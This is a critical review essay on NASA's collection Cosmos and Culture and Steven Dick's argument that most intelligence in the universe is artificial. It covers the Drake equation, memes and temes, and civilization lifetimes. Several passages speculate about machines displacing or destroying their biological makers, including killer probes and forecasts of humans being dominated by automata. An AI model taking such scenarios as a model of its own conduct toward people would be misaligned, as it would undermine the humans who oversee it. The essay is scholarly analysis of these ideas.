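# Cosmos and Culture (NASA, 2009) and Steven J. Dick's chapter on the postbiological universe

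## The book, its editors and the idea of cultural evolution

*Cosmos and Culture* (2009) is a collection of fifteen essays that Steven J. Dick and Mark L. Lupisella edited for NASA. It is about cultural evolution, the change over time in knowledge, technology, customs and institutions, which are passed on by learning rather than by genes. The contributors include astronomers, physicists, an anthropologist, a philosopher and a psychologist. They ask how cultural evolution fits into the history of the universe and whether it also happens on other planets. Some expect culture to produce machines more intelligent than their makers. Dick goes furthest, arguing that most intelligence in the universe may already be artificial.

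Dick is an astronomer and historian of science who served as NASA's Chief Historian. His earlier books include *The Biological Universe* (1996), a history of the debate over extraterrestrial life. Lupisella is an engineer and scientist at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Their collection is part of NASA's History Series and follows a 2007 volume in the series, edited by Dick and Roger Launius, on how spaceflight has affected society. Dick and Lupisella give two reasons for covering alien cultures, an unusual topic for a government history programme. They say that NASA's mandate includes long-range studies of the benefits and problems of space activity. They also say that much of the agency's science fills gaps in the story of cosmic evolution, the largest of which, in their view, is whether humans are alone.

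Cosmic evolution is the idea that the universe has a single history of physical, then biological, then cultural change. Matter formed galaxies, stars and planets. Life began on at least one planet, and one form of life built societies. The astronomer Eric Chaisson explains in the opening chapter that energy flowing through a star, an organism or a society allows order to build up there, while disorder grows by a larger amount in the surroundings.

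The editors complain that the cultural part of this history moves fastest and has been studied least. Humans 10,000 years ago had much the same bodies as now, but almost everything else about their lives was different. Yet the scientific study of cultural change languished for most of a century after Darwin's death, and the researchers who revived it have studied only cultures on Earth. The editors argue that the study of culture could gain from considering life on other worlds, as biology has. The comparison is fair up to a point, but biology gained better questions rather than examples of alien life, since astrobiology, as the editors concede, has yet to find any life beyond Earth.

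The editors call "culture" an "amorphous and ambiguous" term, decline to define it, and let each contributor use it differently. As a result, two contributors who seem to disagree about where culture is heading may mean different things by the word. The editors also admit a bias towards scientific, mechanistic and perhaps reductionist views, and say that Eastern perspectives are not properly represented.

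In his own chapter, *Cosmocultural Evolution*, Lupisella defines culture as the collective manifestation of value, and value as whatever matters to sufficiently complex agents. He distinguishes world views in which the cosmos shapes culture but culture has little significance for the cosmos from those in which each is significant for the other. He calls the second kind "cosmocultural evolution".

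The book has three parts. The first sets out cosmic evolution in two chapters, by Chaisson and Dick. The second has five chapters on cultural evolution, including Susan Blackmore's warning about runaway copying and John Smart's theory of a developing universe. The third has eight chapters that connect cosmos and culture, including Lupisella's essay, James Gardner's on an intelligent universe, Seth Shostak's on how long civilizations last, and Dick's on artificial successors.

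### The search for other civilizations

In the book's second chapter, *Cosmic Evolution*, Dick recounts how the idea of cosmic evolution took about a century to become a research programme. Nineteenth-century writers had a theory of how the solar system formed, Darwin's theory of how life evolved, and the philosopher Herbert Spencer's extension of evolution to society, but almost no evidence for life elsewhere. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, put the odds against a being equal to man on another planet at a hundred million million to one. Early twentieth-century astronomers also believed that planets formed only when two stars nearly collided, which would make planetary systems extremely rare. Between 1943 and 1958, the accepted estimate of the number of planetary systems in the galaxy rose from 100 to one billion, mostly because of changes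 in theory and a few doubtful observations.

In 1953 Stanley Miller and Harold Urey made amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, under conditions that might have resembled the early Earth. Six years later Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison showed that existing radio telescopes could detect signals from other stars. In 1960 the astronomer Frank Drake began listening for such signals, which started SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. SETI relies mostly on radio. NASA spent about $55 million on a SETI programme before Congress ended it in 1993, and searches have continued with private money.

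For a meeting of eleven people at Green Bank, West Virginia, in 1961, Drake wrote down what a searcher would need to know. The Drake equation estimates N, the number of technological civilizations in the galaxy, as a product of seven factors:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

- R is the number of suitable stars that form each year.
- fp is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
- ne is the number of planets in each such system with an environment fit for life.
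- fl is the fraction of those planets on which life appears.
- fi is the fraction of living planets on which intelligence emerges.
- fc is the fraction of intelligent species that develop a technological civilization.
- L is the lifetime of such a civilization in years.

Multiplying the first six factors gives the number of new civilizations each year, and multiplying that by L gives the number in existence at one time. For the same reason, a town with 100 births a year and lifespans of 80 years has about 8,000 people. If the first six factors multiply to roughly one, N roughly equals L, and estimating N only requires estimating how long civilizations last.

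Nobody knows most of these values. Dick reports estimates of N from one (ourselves) to many millions, and says that Drake and most of his colleagues regarded the equation as a way of organizing ignorance. By 2009 astronomers had made real progress only on fp. They estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of Sun-like stars have gas giants, which is a minimum for fp because it leaves out smaller planets.

The Fermi paradox, which dates from 1950, is the puzzle that old civilizations should have had time to reach us, yet we see none. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler later developed it into an argument that a species with space travel could colonize the galaxy in a few million years, a short time compared with the galaxy's age, so the absence of colonists here means there is no such species. Tipler concluded that SETI should stop. Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, takes the argument seriously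 and accepts its long timescales, but he rejects the conclusion. The argument assumes that old civilizations behave like expanding biological ones, and he thinks cultural evolution could have changed them too much for that.

### Stages or selection

How culture evolves determines whether anyone can predict what old civilizations become, and Dick describes two broad models. In the Spencerian model, named after Herbert Spencer, societies pass through fixed stages from simple to complex and lower to higher. In the Darwinian model, ideas and practices vary, some spread more than others, and the mix changes without a set direction.

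A Spencerian, for example, would call farming the step above foraging, which a society reaches when it is ready. A Darwinian would say it spread under particular conditions and did not necessarily make life better. Many archaeologists now think people turned to farming as an inefficient fallback when easily available food ran short.

Most social scientists reject the Spencerian model as too simple. The Darwinian one has many versions, from the biologist E. O. Wilson's sociobiology, which looks for the biological basis of social behaviour, to mathematical models that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson built with tools from population genetics. None has won general acceptance, and Boyd and Richerson say that theirs cannot yet make quantitative predictions. Dick makes a larger concession before his main argument begins. He writes that even a good theory of cultural evolution could not predict our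 own future, let alone that of extraterrestrials. He therefore has to extrapolate from current trends in discussing artificial intelligence, with the help of a few very general principles.

### Denning's warnings

*Social Evolution* (Denning, 2009) is the book's survey of the field. Kathryn Denning, an anthropologist at York University in Canada who has worked closely with SETI researchers, uses "social evolution" and "cultural evolution" interchangeably. She argues that SETI rests on three premises: that evolution on Earth tends to produce complexity, that it works the same way elsewhere, and that it therefore produces roughly similar results wherever conditions allow. Astronomers find the last two natural because the laws of physics are the same everywhere, but researchers who study evolution dispute all three. She also finds that SETI writers tend to treat human history as one story, rely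 on single analogies from it, and extrapolate more boldly than most social scientists would.

Denning first cautions that the evidence about past civilizations is incomplete. Cahokia, a Native American site near the Mississippi, covers almost six square miles, and people lived there for at least six centuries. In 1975 the archaeologist Robert Hall noted that his colleagues had explored less than a quarter of one per cent of it. He compared giving a confident account of Cahokia to working out how Congress operates from the contents of a single wastebasket. Denning adds that more digging would only partly help, because scholars decide for themselves where one civilization ends and the next begins.

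The Spencerian model still has some support, and she discusses the best of it. The anthropologists Peter Peregrine, Carol Ember and Melvin Ember took a random sample of 20 archaeological cases and found traits that form a ladder, so that a society with any one trait also has all those below it. Trade with other societies was at the bottom, followed by food production, social stratification or slavery, full-time officials, full-time craftsmen, states of 10,000 people, towns of more than 1,000 and, at the top, writing. The order generally matched the chronology of eight regions, although traits often arrived in bursts. They concluded that cultural evolution has universal patterns.

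Denning doubts that the result can support such broad conclusions. The pattern may look strong because the cases are early civilizations with similar outcomes. A ladder also leaves out causes. The anthropologist Stephen Chrisomalis pointed out that fire, farming, writing and steam engines would form a perfect ladder for any number of cultures without showing how one led to another. The check against dates strengthens the study, but a sequence that ends at writing gives little support to a forecast about what follows radio and computers.

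Darwin's ideas are hard to apply to culture, partly because people change their culture on purpose. Biologists can draw family trees because most animals and plants inherit their genes from their parents, but societies also copy their neighbours. Charles Nunn and colleagues used a computer simulation to test whether tree-based methods still work when societies copy each other, and found them reliable only under quite specific conditions.

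Her longest example is collapse, which bears directly on L. Between about 800 and 1100, people abandoned some lowland Maya centres while others thrived. People have lived at Lamanai, in Belize, since at least 1000 BC, and millions of Maya are alive today, although popular accounts say they vanished. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter reviewed the archaeological cases and found none that confirms the familiar story of a society that outgrew its resources and collapsed. If scholars cannot agree on whether the Maya collapsed, an estimate of L based on the fall of past civilizations deserves little trust.

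Denning also has a moral worry, because ranking cultures has done real harm. Victorian theories of "savagery, barbarism, and civilization" helped to justify colonial rule, and white settler states in Africa credited Great Zimbabwe to Phoenicians or Arabs to deny that Africans had built it. This history is one reason anthropologists distrust grand schemes. But she also rejects using the accidents of human history to prove that SETI must fail. She thinks the search is worth making, although the odds are unknown. She wants specific claims that researchers can test against the record on Earth, and she allows that they may decide to stop extrapolating from it.

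### Dennett's case for memes

The philosopher Daniel Dennett is more confident that Darwin's logic applies to culture. Dennett (1999), in *The Evolution of Culture*, which he first gave as a lecture at Oxford, starts with an ant that climbs to the top of a grass stalk and gains nothing by it. The ant climbs because a parasitic worm has invaded its brain. To reproduce, the worm needs a sheep to eat the ant. A biologist therefore has to ask who benefits in order to explain the climb.

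Dennett asks the same question about culture. The usual account treats songs, tools and beliefs as goods that people keep because they want them. He does not deny that this explains a great deal, but he suggests that some items may spread because they are good at spreading, whether they help their carriers, harm them or make no difference. He uses the biologist Richard Dawkins's notion of the meme, a unit of culture, such as a tune, a skill or an idea, that is copied from person to person.

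He illustrates the idea with music. One of our ancestors drums on a log for no reason, others find the habit catching, and it spreads even if it wastes energy. Hummed variants then compete for attention, and people favour the ones they enjoy without meaning to improve anything, much as dog owners changed their breeds by keeping the best dogs. Deliberate breeding comes last, as when Bach took hymn tunes that congregations had been humming for generations and developed them into cantatas. Conscious design is a special case of selection, so there is no need to choose between the two.

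Wilson had written that "genes hold culture on a leash". Dennett replies that they are a launching pad, because each new taste or goal can lead to another until people end up far from anything their genes favour. He thinks any imaginable culture can be reached, including some that would end in extinction. If he is right, biology sets no firm limit on what a culture might become and gives little help in predicting which possibilities will come about.

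Dennett's lecture offers little evidence, and he hardly claims otherwise. He calls the story of the drummer a "Just-so Story", and in a note he describes Dawkins's original proposal as hardly a theory, with no mathematical models or quantitative predictions. He defends a point of view from which to compare explanations. Denning quotes the economist Richard Nelson, who thinks social scientists should reject close parallels between genes and memes but can accept the looser claim that culture changes through variation and selection. The evidence in both chapters seems to support this looser claim but not much more.

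### Dick's two chapters

Dick ends his history of cosmic evolution with three possible destinies for humanity. In a physical universe, life is extremely rare, and our descendants may spread through a galaxy of empty worlds. They would have to leave Earth eventually, because in about two billion years a brighter Sun will set off a runaway greenhouse effect. In a biological universe, intelligence is common, and humans will almost certainly interact with extraterrestrials. In what Dick calls a postbiological universe, most intelligence has moved beyond flesh and blood to artificial intelligence. He says nobody yet knows which of these universes we live in.

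Chapter 14, in which Dick makes the case for the postbiological universe, reprints his paper from the *International Journal of Astrobiology*, Dick (2003), *Cultural evolution, the postbiological universe and SETI*. The journal put it online in June 2003, when he worked at the US Naval Observatory. He returned to the theme in a paper for an astronautical congress, Dick (2006), *The Postbiological Universe*, where he again complained that SETI researchers ignore cultural evolution, the fastest-acting part of the Drake equation. The evidence on artificial intelligence in the 2009 chapter therefore dates from 2003 or earlier, and the forecasts he relies on most come from books of 1988, 1994 and 1999.

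## Dick's argument that most intelligence is artificial

Dick calls a universe postbiological if most of its intelligence is artificial. It can still contain biological intelligence, such as humans, and any amount of simpler life. His argument that we may live in such a universe rests on two methodological rules and three premises about civilizations.

One rule is Stapledonian thinking, which means reasoning about biology and culture over astronomical spans of time. The name comes from Olaf Stapledon, a British philosopher whose novels *Last and First Men* (1930) and *Star Maker* (1937) did this in fiction. Historians think in thousands of years, anthropologists in millions and astronomers in billions, though astronomers think mostly about the physical universe. SETI researchers come closer, often saying that extraterrestrials must be older and wiser than us, but they still look for beings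 with technology like ours. Dick attributes this to a practical wish to search with the instruments they have.

The other rule is to treat culture as part of cosmic evolution, and therefore as part of the Drake equation. In Tipler's version of the Fermi paradox, self-replicating von Neumann machines do the colonizing while their biological makers stay in control. Dick replies that the makers' culture may have kept changing until the machines became the main form of intelligence.

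### Age and lifetime

Dick's first premise is that the oldest civilizations could be billions of years old. The universe is 13.7 billion years old, and he assumes that the oldest Sun-like stars formed within about its first billion years. By then, earlier stars had made enough heavy elements for rocky planets. If intelligence takes another five billion years to evolve, roughly as long as it took on Earth, it first appeared about 7.5 billion years ago. In our galaxy, whose oldest stars formed 10 to 11 billion years ago, the same reasoning puts its first appearance at four to five billion years ago.

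After comparing this with other astronomers' estimates, Dick puts the maximum age of a civilization at 1.7 to 8 billion years. The lower figure does not belong in that range because it is Norris's estimate, in *How Old is ET?*, of the median age of existing civilizations. Norris assumed that Sun-like stars have formed at a steady rate for ten billion years and that civilizations appear after five billion years and die with their stars. On those assumptions, the oldest civilization would be five billion years old. Ages would be spread evenly from zero to five billion years, so the median should be 2.5 billion years, not 1.7 billion.

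The error matters little, because Dick's argument would hold even if the dates were off by a billion years. More recent figures also support a long head start. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, gives the average age of the galaxy's rocky planets as about seven billion years. If life is common and takes as long to develop technology as it did on Earth, other civilizations would be 2.5 billion years ahead of us on average. But Crawford doubts that condition and suspects that technological beings are very rare.

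Civilizations may also die long before they reach such ages, so the next premise concerns L. Our own civilization, the only known example, has had radio for about a century, so L is at least 100 years. Dick thinks it is probably much longer. He points out that civilization as a whole has survived for five thousand years, although many individual civilizations have fallen. He expects that even a nuclear world war would leave enough of it intact that it would not have to start over.

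Natural disasters worry Dick more. A comet or asteroid large enough to bring down civilization might hit Earth every 300,000 years, and mass extinctions like the one that killed the dinosaurs come tens of millions of years apart. Norris calculated that supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, both violent explosions in space, should destroy almost all life on Earth about every 200 million years. Life has lasted at least four billion years, so either the calculation is wrong or we have been extraordinarily lucky. Dick prefers a later study, which estimated that gamma-ray bursts affect life about every ten million years but don't necessarily cause a catastrophe.

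Dick concludes that L lies between 100 years and tens of millions of years, or could reach billions if a civilization learns to prevent such disasters or settles in space. The figure of tens of millions depends on the unstated assumption that civilization would recover from the impacts expected every 300,000 years. He also cites the philosopher John Leslie, who gave civilization a 70 per cent chance of lasting five more centuries and thought it could then last for millions of years. These are informed guesses, and Dick admits that estimates of L depend on how optimistic people are.

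Our failure to find other civilizations may set an upper limit on how long they last. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, suppose that the galaxy has about a million habitable Earth-like planets and that each produces a technological civilization once in five billion years. If those civilizations lasted more than about 5,000 years, we would expect to share the galaxy with others. The limit rises if fewer planets produce civilizations. Dick could also answer that old civilizations are hard to notice, but his argument only requires them to last long enough to change from biology to machines, which takes much less than 5,000 years.

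### The Intelligence Principle

The third premise is that cultural evolution eventually overtakes biological evolution and produces something far beyond biological intelligence. Natural selection would need millions of years to give humans much better brains, but culture can transform a civilization in thousands. Dick therefore thinks a technological civilization has enough time for this change even if its lifetime, L, is modest.

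Dick expects culture to move towards greater intelligence because of the Intelligence Principle. This principle holds that "the maintenance, improvement and perpetuation of knowledge and intelligence" is culture's central driving force, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved".

Dick bases the principle on competition. People, groups and societies seek better education, information and technology because these give them an advantage. *Homo sapiens* outcompeted other human species with the help of a larger brain and greater intelligence. Dick expects cultural evolution to work the same way, so a society that could increase its intelligence but chose not to would endanger itself. He thinks AI offers the most room for improvement, because the structure of the human brain limits what genetic engineering can do. Biotechnology and nanotechnology would help build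 AI, and space travel would spread it.

Dick's argument works best where rivals compete and more intelligence helps them win. It applies less to a planet with a single government, or to a society that has already outpaced its rivals. Dick also moves too quickly from using AI to becoming AI. Biological people who keep machines as tools can improve their knowledge too, and he does not show that they would lose to a society that had let its machines take over.

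Dick relies on three forecasters for evidence that the handover to machines is coming. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in 1988 that machines would become as complex as people within a century and then take over from them. He compared this to the way DNA or RNA may have replaced a simpler carrier of heredity, such as clay. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to have their brains scanned and willingly live on as software. Tipler wrote in 1994 that a machine at least as intelligent as a human was about thirty years away. He thought such machines would improve human lives and did not necessarily expect them to take over. All three expected machines to match human intelligence, but Tipler's forecast gives little support to the idea that biological civilization is brief.

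Dick then explains what different values of L would mean. He measures L from when a civilization enters the age of electronic computers, which on Earth began at almost the same time as radio communication.

| L in years | Stage of cultural evolution | Effect on SETI |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Biological | Civilizations are scarce but at a level comparable to ours, so a search for radio or light signals could work |
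| 100 to 1,000 | Hybrid of machine and biology, or cyborg | Hybrid techniques |
| Over 1,000 | Postbiological | Advanced AI, and direct contact by radio or light is unlikely |

Dick's reasoning for the boundaries is loose. He allows a few hundred years for a civilization to conceive, design, build and launch intelligent machines, but elsewhere says the change might take a few thousand. He also calls a postbiological universe "possible" at the start of the passage but almost certain by the end, provided that L exceeds 1,000 years.

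### One civilization in a million

Dick claims that only one civilization in a million is biological. He reaches this figure by assuming that the biological phase lasts about a thousand years and comparing that with the billion years or more that intelligence has had to develop.

A simple calculation, which is not Dick's, shows what the figure depends on. Suppose that new civilizations appear at a constant rate. Each spends B years in its biological phase, and a share s of them then become postbiological and last another P years. As in the Drake equation, the number of each kind in existence is the number that begin each year multiplied by how long they last. The birth rate appears in both numbers and cancels out:

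postbiological civilizations ÷ biological civilizations = s × P ÷ B

The values below are illustrations, except that the top row reproduces Dick's figure.

| Share that make the transition (s) | Postbiological phase (P) | Biological phase (B) | Postbiological to biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 billion years | 1,000 years | 1,000,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 billion years | 1,000 years | 1,000 to 1 |
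| 1 in 100 | 10,000 years | 1,000 years | 1 to 10 |

Dick's conclusion can hold even if very few civilizations become postbiological, as long as those few last an extremely long time. It fails if they are both rare and only moderately long-lived. Even if every civilization becomes postbiological at 1,000 years, its lifetime L has to exceed 2,000 years for most civilizations at any time to be postbiological. If each dies at 1,500 years, it spends twice as long in its biological phase as in its postbiological one, so most are biological. If L were 5,000 years, the limit that Rahvar and Rouhani derived for a crowded galaxy, postbiological civilizations would outnumber biological ones four to one. These ratios count civilizations, not minds, so a claim about most intelligence also depends on how many minds each civilization contains.

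The part of Dick's argument that favours long-lived civilizations is sound. Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, compare the effect to an old forest, where trees that reach 1,000 years might be one per cent of all trees that ever grow but ten per cent of those standing on a given day, because each stands for so long. When they assumed that most intelligences die early and a few last very long, those we could detect had twice the average lifetime of the whole population. The effect is stronger if habitats are rare. Manuel Scherf and a colleague told a 2025 conference that any civilization sharing the galaxy with ours would have to be at least 280,000 years old, according to *SETI & Technosignatures* (2025).

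It is much harder to know how many civilizations make the transition. De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, ran the Drake equation at least 100,000 times for biological and for artificial intelligence, with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Artificial intelligence required an extra step, building an AI that could communicate between stars, but had a median lifetime of a million years, against 1,000 for biological intelligence. The two effects roughly cancelled, giving medians of 0.68 artificial and 0.46 biological intelligences in the galaxy. With a median artificial lifetime of 100 million years, the median number of artificial intelligences rose to 103.

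The near tie depends on giving the two kinds of intelligence different lifetimes. When De Visscher gave them the same lifetimes, biological intelligences came out about 100 times as numerous, although the hurdle as described should have made them only about ten times as numerous. The paper still concludes that AI is more likely than biological intelligence to dominate the galaxy, with a probability of 48 per cent against 16 per cent, and gives a 36 per cent chance that neither does. Part of AI's lead comes from an assumption that it spreads faster, so a galaxy with both kinds counts as dominated by AI even if biological intelligences are more numerous.

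### Objections and replies

The argument assumes strong AI, by which Dick means that machines can functionally equal or surpass human intelligence. He acknowledges that this is contentious and cites the philosopher John Searle. In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a program for answering messages in Chinese, and people outside believe he understands them. Searle concludes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, that a program can make a computer appear to understand language but cannot give it real understanding. Dick replies that strong AI should prove increasingly true as people have more time to develop it, and that older civilizations have already had that time.

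More time would not answer Searle's argument, which applies to any program, however good. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* says that he was attacking strong AI, by which he meant the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. Dick's forecast doesn't depend on that claim if intelligence means performance, because machines could outperform people at every task and satisfy his definition without understanding anything. Kurzweil's route does depend on it, because if Searle is right, people who moved into software would have left behind only machines that behaved like them.

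Dick also considers whether societies might limit AI on moral grounds. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama had argued in 2002 for regulating biotechnology to preserve human nature, and AI could change far more than biotechnology could. Dick grants that Moravec and Kurzweil may underestimate such resistance, since people who fight over abortion would surely fight over the replacement of their species. He answers that the objections may fade over centuries as the Intelligence Principle takes effect. This answer is circular because it assumes the principle is true, and a society that chose restraint and kept to it would be a counterexample.

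A better reply, suggested by the worked example, is that restraint would have to succeed almost everywhere, because a few civilizations that abandoned it and lasted a billion years could outnumber all the biological ones. That would support the claim that most intelligence in the universe is artificial, but it would not show that humans, or any particular species, will become postbiological.

His weakest reply concerns the lack of a theory of cultural change. He says AI will still be a leading force in 3001 on current trends, unless human thought changes as much as it did with the rise of Western science. Yet he also says that nobody a thousand years ago could have predicted space travel or genetic engineering, and that the next thousand years will bring important ideas we cannot imagine. That is a good reason to expect great change, but also a reason to doubt any forecast of what it will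 be.

Dick acknowledges these gaps more openly in *Don't expect ET to be like us* (*New Scientist*, 2008). He lists four assumptions: that intelligence drives culture, that strong AI is possible, that culture makes long-term progress, and that postbiological beings do not themselves undergo cultural evolution. He says the argument lacks "deductive rigour", although earlier in the article he calls a postbiological universe seemingly inevitable. The fourth assumption conflicts with chapter 14, where he expects the machines to keep evolving, perhaps into something beyond AI.

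### The machines and how to look for them

Dick describes the machines' general abilities but does not guess what they look like. They would repair and upgrade themselves part by part and build improved copies. Each generation would inherit everything the previous one knew, whereas human children have to learn from the beginning. He calls this effective immortality, because what matters most about the machine survives. The machines would also tolerate vacuum, radiation, acceleration and extreme temperatures far better than living things can.

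SETI would then have to look in more places, because such machines would not need Sun-like stars or even planets, and might roam the galaxy or send out small probes. In *Post-biological Implications for SETI* (2002), a reply to an earlier version of the argument, the futurist Tough suggested looking for probes in our own solar system and using the web to invite any that are listening to respond. Crawford also favours searching the solar system, because an artefact could remain there long after its makers had disappeared, whereas a radio search only works if their signals are reaching us now.

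The signals might be hard to find as well. Dick thinks the machines could use radio among themselves, since beings that live for ages can wait for replies across interstellar distances. They would have little reason to address creatures as undeveloped as us, so we might have to intercept messages meant for others, which is harder than receiving a signal aimed at Earth. Their minds could also be so different from ours that communication would be impossible.

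*SETI's blind spot* (2026) gives another reason to expect silence. It models how long a civilization's technology takes to grow through the range we can detect. If AI makes technology double about every five years, the detectable period lasts about 100 years. For postbiological civilizations with much faster growth, it falls below about 20 years. These results depend on growth continuing at those rates, but they support the bottom row of Dick's table.

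He also expects postbiological machines to listen more than they send, because the Intelligence Principle gives them a reason to collect knowledge. They might study young civilizations as anthropologists study human origins, and could be closer to us than we think. He therefore wants researchers to consider how to write messages for an artificial reader. This infers a lot from one motive, since curious machines might equally start conversations to learn more. Dick concedes at the end of the chapter that we do not know what would motivate them.

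### What he says about danger

Dick says that immortal machines could do great good or great evil on a scale no biological species could match. He takes his examples from science fiction. Isaac Asimov's robots try to steer events for the better under laws that forbid them to harm humans. Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers are machines that hunt down and destroy life. Dick notes that a machine could get such a purpose from its makers or from its own later evolution. He also repeats the scientist and novelist David Brin's observation that killer probes would explain why we hear nothing from other civilizations.

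The chapter's bluntest warning comes from Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway's 1966 book *Intelligence in the Universe*. They told any society developing highly intelligent automata to resign itself to complete domination by them. They thought the only way to prevent this was to keep the machines well below their makers in intelligence and to regularly destroy them or wipe their memories. They had no doubt that machines could think, and *The Mind of the Machine* quotes them as saying that a general-purpose computer can do so "in every sense of the word".

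Dick quotes this warning as an early forecast and does not discuss whether the remedy would work. His principle implies that the remedy would not last, since a society that kept its machines stupid would give up the advantage he thinks every society must pursue. He proposes no other way of making AI safe.

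## What other contributors said about artificial intelligence

Dick expects machines to take over because societies compete to become more intelligent. The psychologist Susan Blackmore gives a different reason in her chapter of Dick and Lupisella's collection. She thinks that culture evolves because people copy one another, that machines are beginning to do the copying, and that they could displace us even if nobody, including the machines, wanted it.

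### Blackmore on genes, memes and temes

Like Dennett, Blackmore applies Darwin's logic beyond biology. She argues that wherever copies vary and only some survive, later copies must fit their surroundings better. Following Dawkins, she calls the information that evolves this way a "replicator."

Earth's first replicator was the gene. Genes built bodies, and humans became good enough at imitation to copy songs, skills and ideas, which are memes, the second replicator. People then made books, printing presses and computers to store and spread their memes. Blackmore thinks this equipment is starting to support a third replicator, information that machines copy, vary and select without human brains. She calls it the teme, from "technological meme".

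Boyd and Richerson treat culture as an adaptation that helped human genes. Blackmore agrees with Dennett that memes can spread even when they harm their carriers. Her main example is the large human brain, which uses a lot of energy and makes childbirth dangerous. She argues that genes for larger brains spread because they made people better at copying whichever memes were succeeding. If she is right, memes have already reshaped their hosts once, and that put the species at risk.

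The move from memes to temes has been gradual. Writing, about five thousand years ago, made memes last longer, but people still did the copying. Printing presses took over the copying, while people still chose what to print. Blackmore thought in 2009 that machines were just beginning to vary and select information as well. Search engines selected which pages people saw, some websites assembled essays from pieces of old ones, and engineers used evolutionary algorithms, which generate many designs and keep the best.

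She did not think any machine yet combined all three processes as a living thing does. A book, for example, does not contain the press that prints it. But she expected computers that repair themselves, power stations that maintain themselves and artificial systems that choose which technology to build. Temes could then continue even if humans died out.

Blackmore's account does not require machines to have goals. She says replicators are "selfish" only in the sense that they multiply whenever conditions allow, whatever the effect on anything else. Technology could therefore exhaust a planet's resources even if no machine were hostile or very intelligent.

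### Her alternative to the Drake equation

Blackmore thinks SETI researchers are wrong to start with intelligence, which she regards as a product of replicators. Memes, for example, created an environment in which a cleverer brain was an advantage. Her equation for the number of civilizations in our galaxy that could communicate with us therefore leaves intelligence out:

N = n × fR1 × fR2 × fR3 × L

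- n is the number of planets in the galaxy.
- fR1 is the fraction of those planets on which a first replicator, such as genes, survives.
- fR2 is the fraction of planets with a first replicator on which a second, such as memes, survives.
- fR3 is the fraction of planets with a second replicator on which a third, such as temes, survives.
- L is the fraction of a planet's life for which the third replicator persists.

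Drake's L is a number of years, but hers is a fraction because she starts with the planets that exist instead of a yearly rate. If a planet lasts ten billion years and its temes last ten million, her L is 0.001. Her N can also include a planet whose machines have outlived their makers.

Each new replicator brings the danger that it will fail to establish itself, destroy the replicator that gave rise to it, or destroy everything. Imitation, for instance, is useful only under certain conditions. If the environment changes slowly, genes can supply the necessary skills, and if it changes fast, individuals do better to learn for themselves.

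Blackmore compares a new replicator to a parasite, which may kill its host or adapt to it. Diseases that pass from parent to child tend to be milder than those that spread between unrelated hosts, because they can spread only if the host has children. She suggests that early humans learned mostly from their families, which may have helped them survive their memes. People now learn more from their peers, so culture may have become more dangerous.

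She lists six possible outcomes once a third replicator takes hold:

| What happens | What survives |
|---|---|
| Temes destroy all life and themselves | Nothing |
| Temes destroy the species that created them, its culture and themselves | Other living things |
| Temes destroy that species and its culture but continue without them | Other living things and temes |
| All three replicators adapt to one another | Genes, memes and temes |
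| The machinery for copying memes merges with the machinery for copying temes | Genes and a combined form of culture |
| A fourth replicator emerges | Unknown |

The first could result from nuclear accidents or drastic climate change. Blackmore thinks the second is more likely on Earth, because bacteria and insects are hard to eliminate. We have had all three replicators for too short a time to know whether they can coexist for long. She sees the beginnings of a merger in brain implants and artificial limbs. A fourth replicator might be a whole culture that sends copies of itself to other planets, where the copies evolve separately, as species do on islands. We should be able to see the effects of such colonization, and she suggests we don't because few civilizations survive the earlier steps.

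Blackmore concedes that memetics is not a thriving science and that nobody knows how to estimate the fractions in her equation. The theory depends on treating memes as replicators in their own right, which Boyd and Richerson reject. But her warning about technology can hold without memetics. A company that sells a harmful product because it sells well poses a similar danger, whether or not the product is called a meme.

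### Shostak on how long civilizations last

The astronomer Seth Shostak is more hopeful about survival. He uses Drake's L, which counts only the years in which a civilization sends signals we could detect. Humans have sent strong high-frequency signals only since the Second World War, so our own L was about 60 years when he wrote.

A large L would make SETI much easier. Project Phoenix, the most thorough search of individual stars at the time, took a decade to examine fewer than 1,000 of them. Even if a new signalling civilization appeared in the galaxy every year, each would have to last about 100 million years for that search to have a good chance of success. Shostak expected new telescopes to examine a thousand times as many stars, which would reduce the required lifetime to between 10,000 and 100,000 years.

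Some earlier estimates of L were very low. In the 1970s, Sebastian von Hoerner thought that population growth would exhaust food and energy within decades and that nuclear war would come within 40 to 80 years. Shostak replies that population growth has since roughly halved, and that even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Biology does not impose a short limit either. A typical species lasts about a million years, and broader groups, such as sharks, have lasted over 100 million.

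Seth Shostak argues that a civilization is in most danger during a short "bottleneck", when it has powerful weapons but only one planet. He expects humans to settle the Moon, Mars, the asteroids and artificial habitats within two centuries. A disaster in one settlement would then leave the others intact. He concludes that L, the lifetime of a communicating civilization in the Drake equation, could exceed a million years and might reach 100 million.

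One of his own calculations suggests a shorter future. It assumes that we are unlikely to be among the first 5 per cent of all people who will ever live. About 100 billion people have been born so far, so with 95 per cent probability the total will not exceed 2,000 billion. If 15 billion people were alive at a time and each lived for 100 years, births would reach that total in about 13,000 years. Shostak notes that settling space would increase the population and shorten the time further. The assumption behind this calculation is controversial, but anyone who accepts it should doubt that humans will last a million years.

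Shostak names three developments that could upset his forecast: genetic engineering, contact with other civilizations, and AI. He thinks intelligent machines would probably end human dominance quickly because, as Dick also argues, they could improve much faster than living things evolve.

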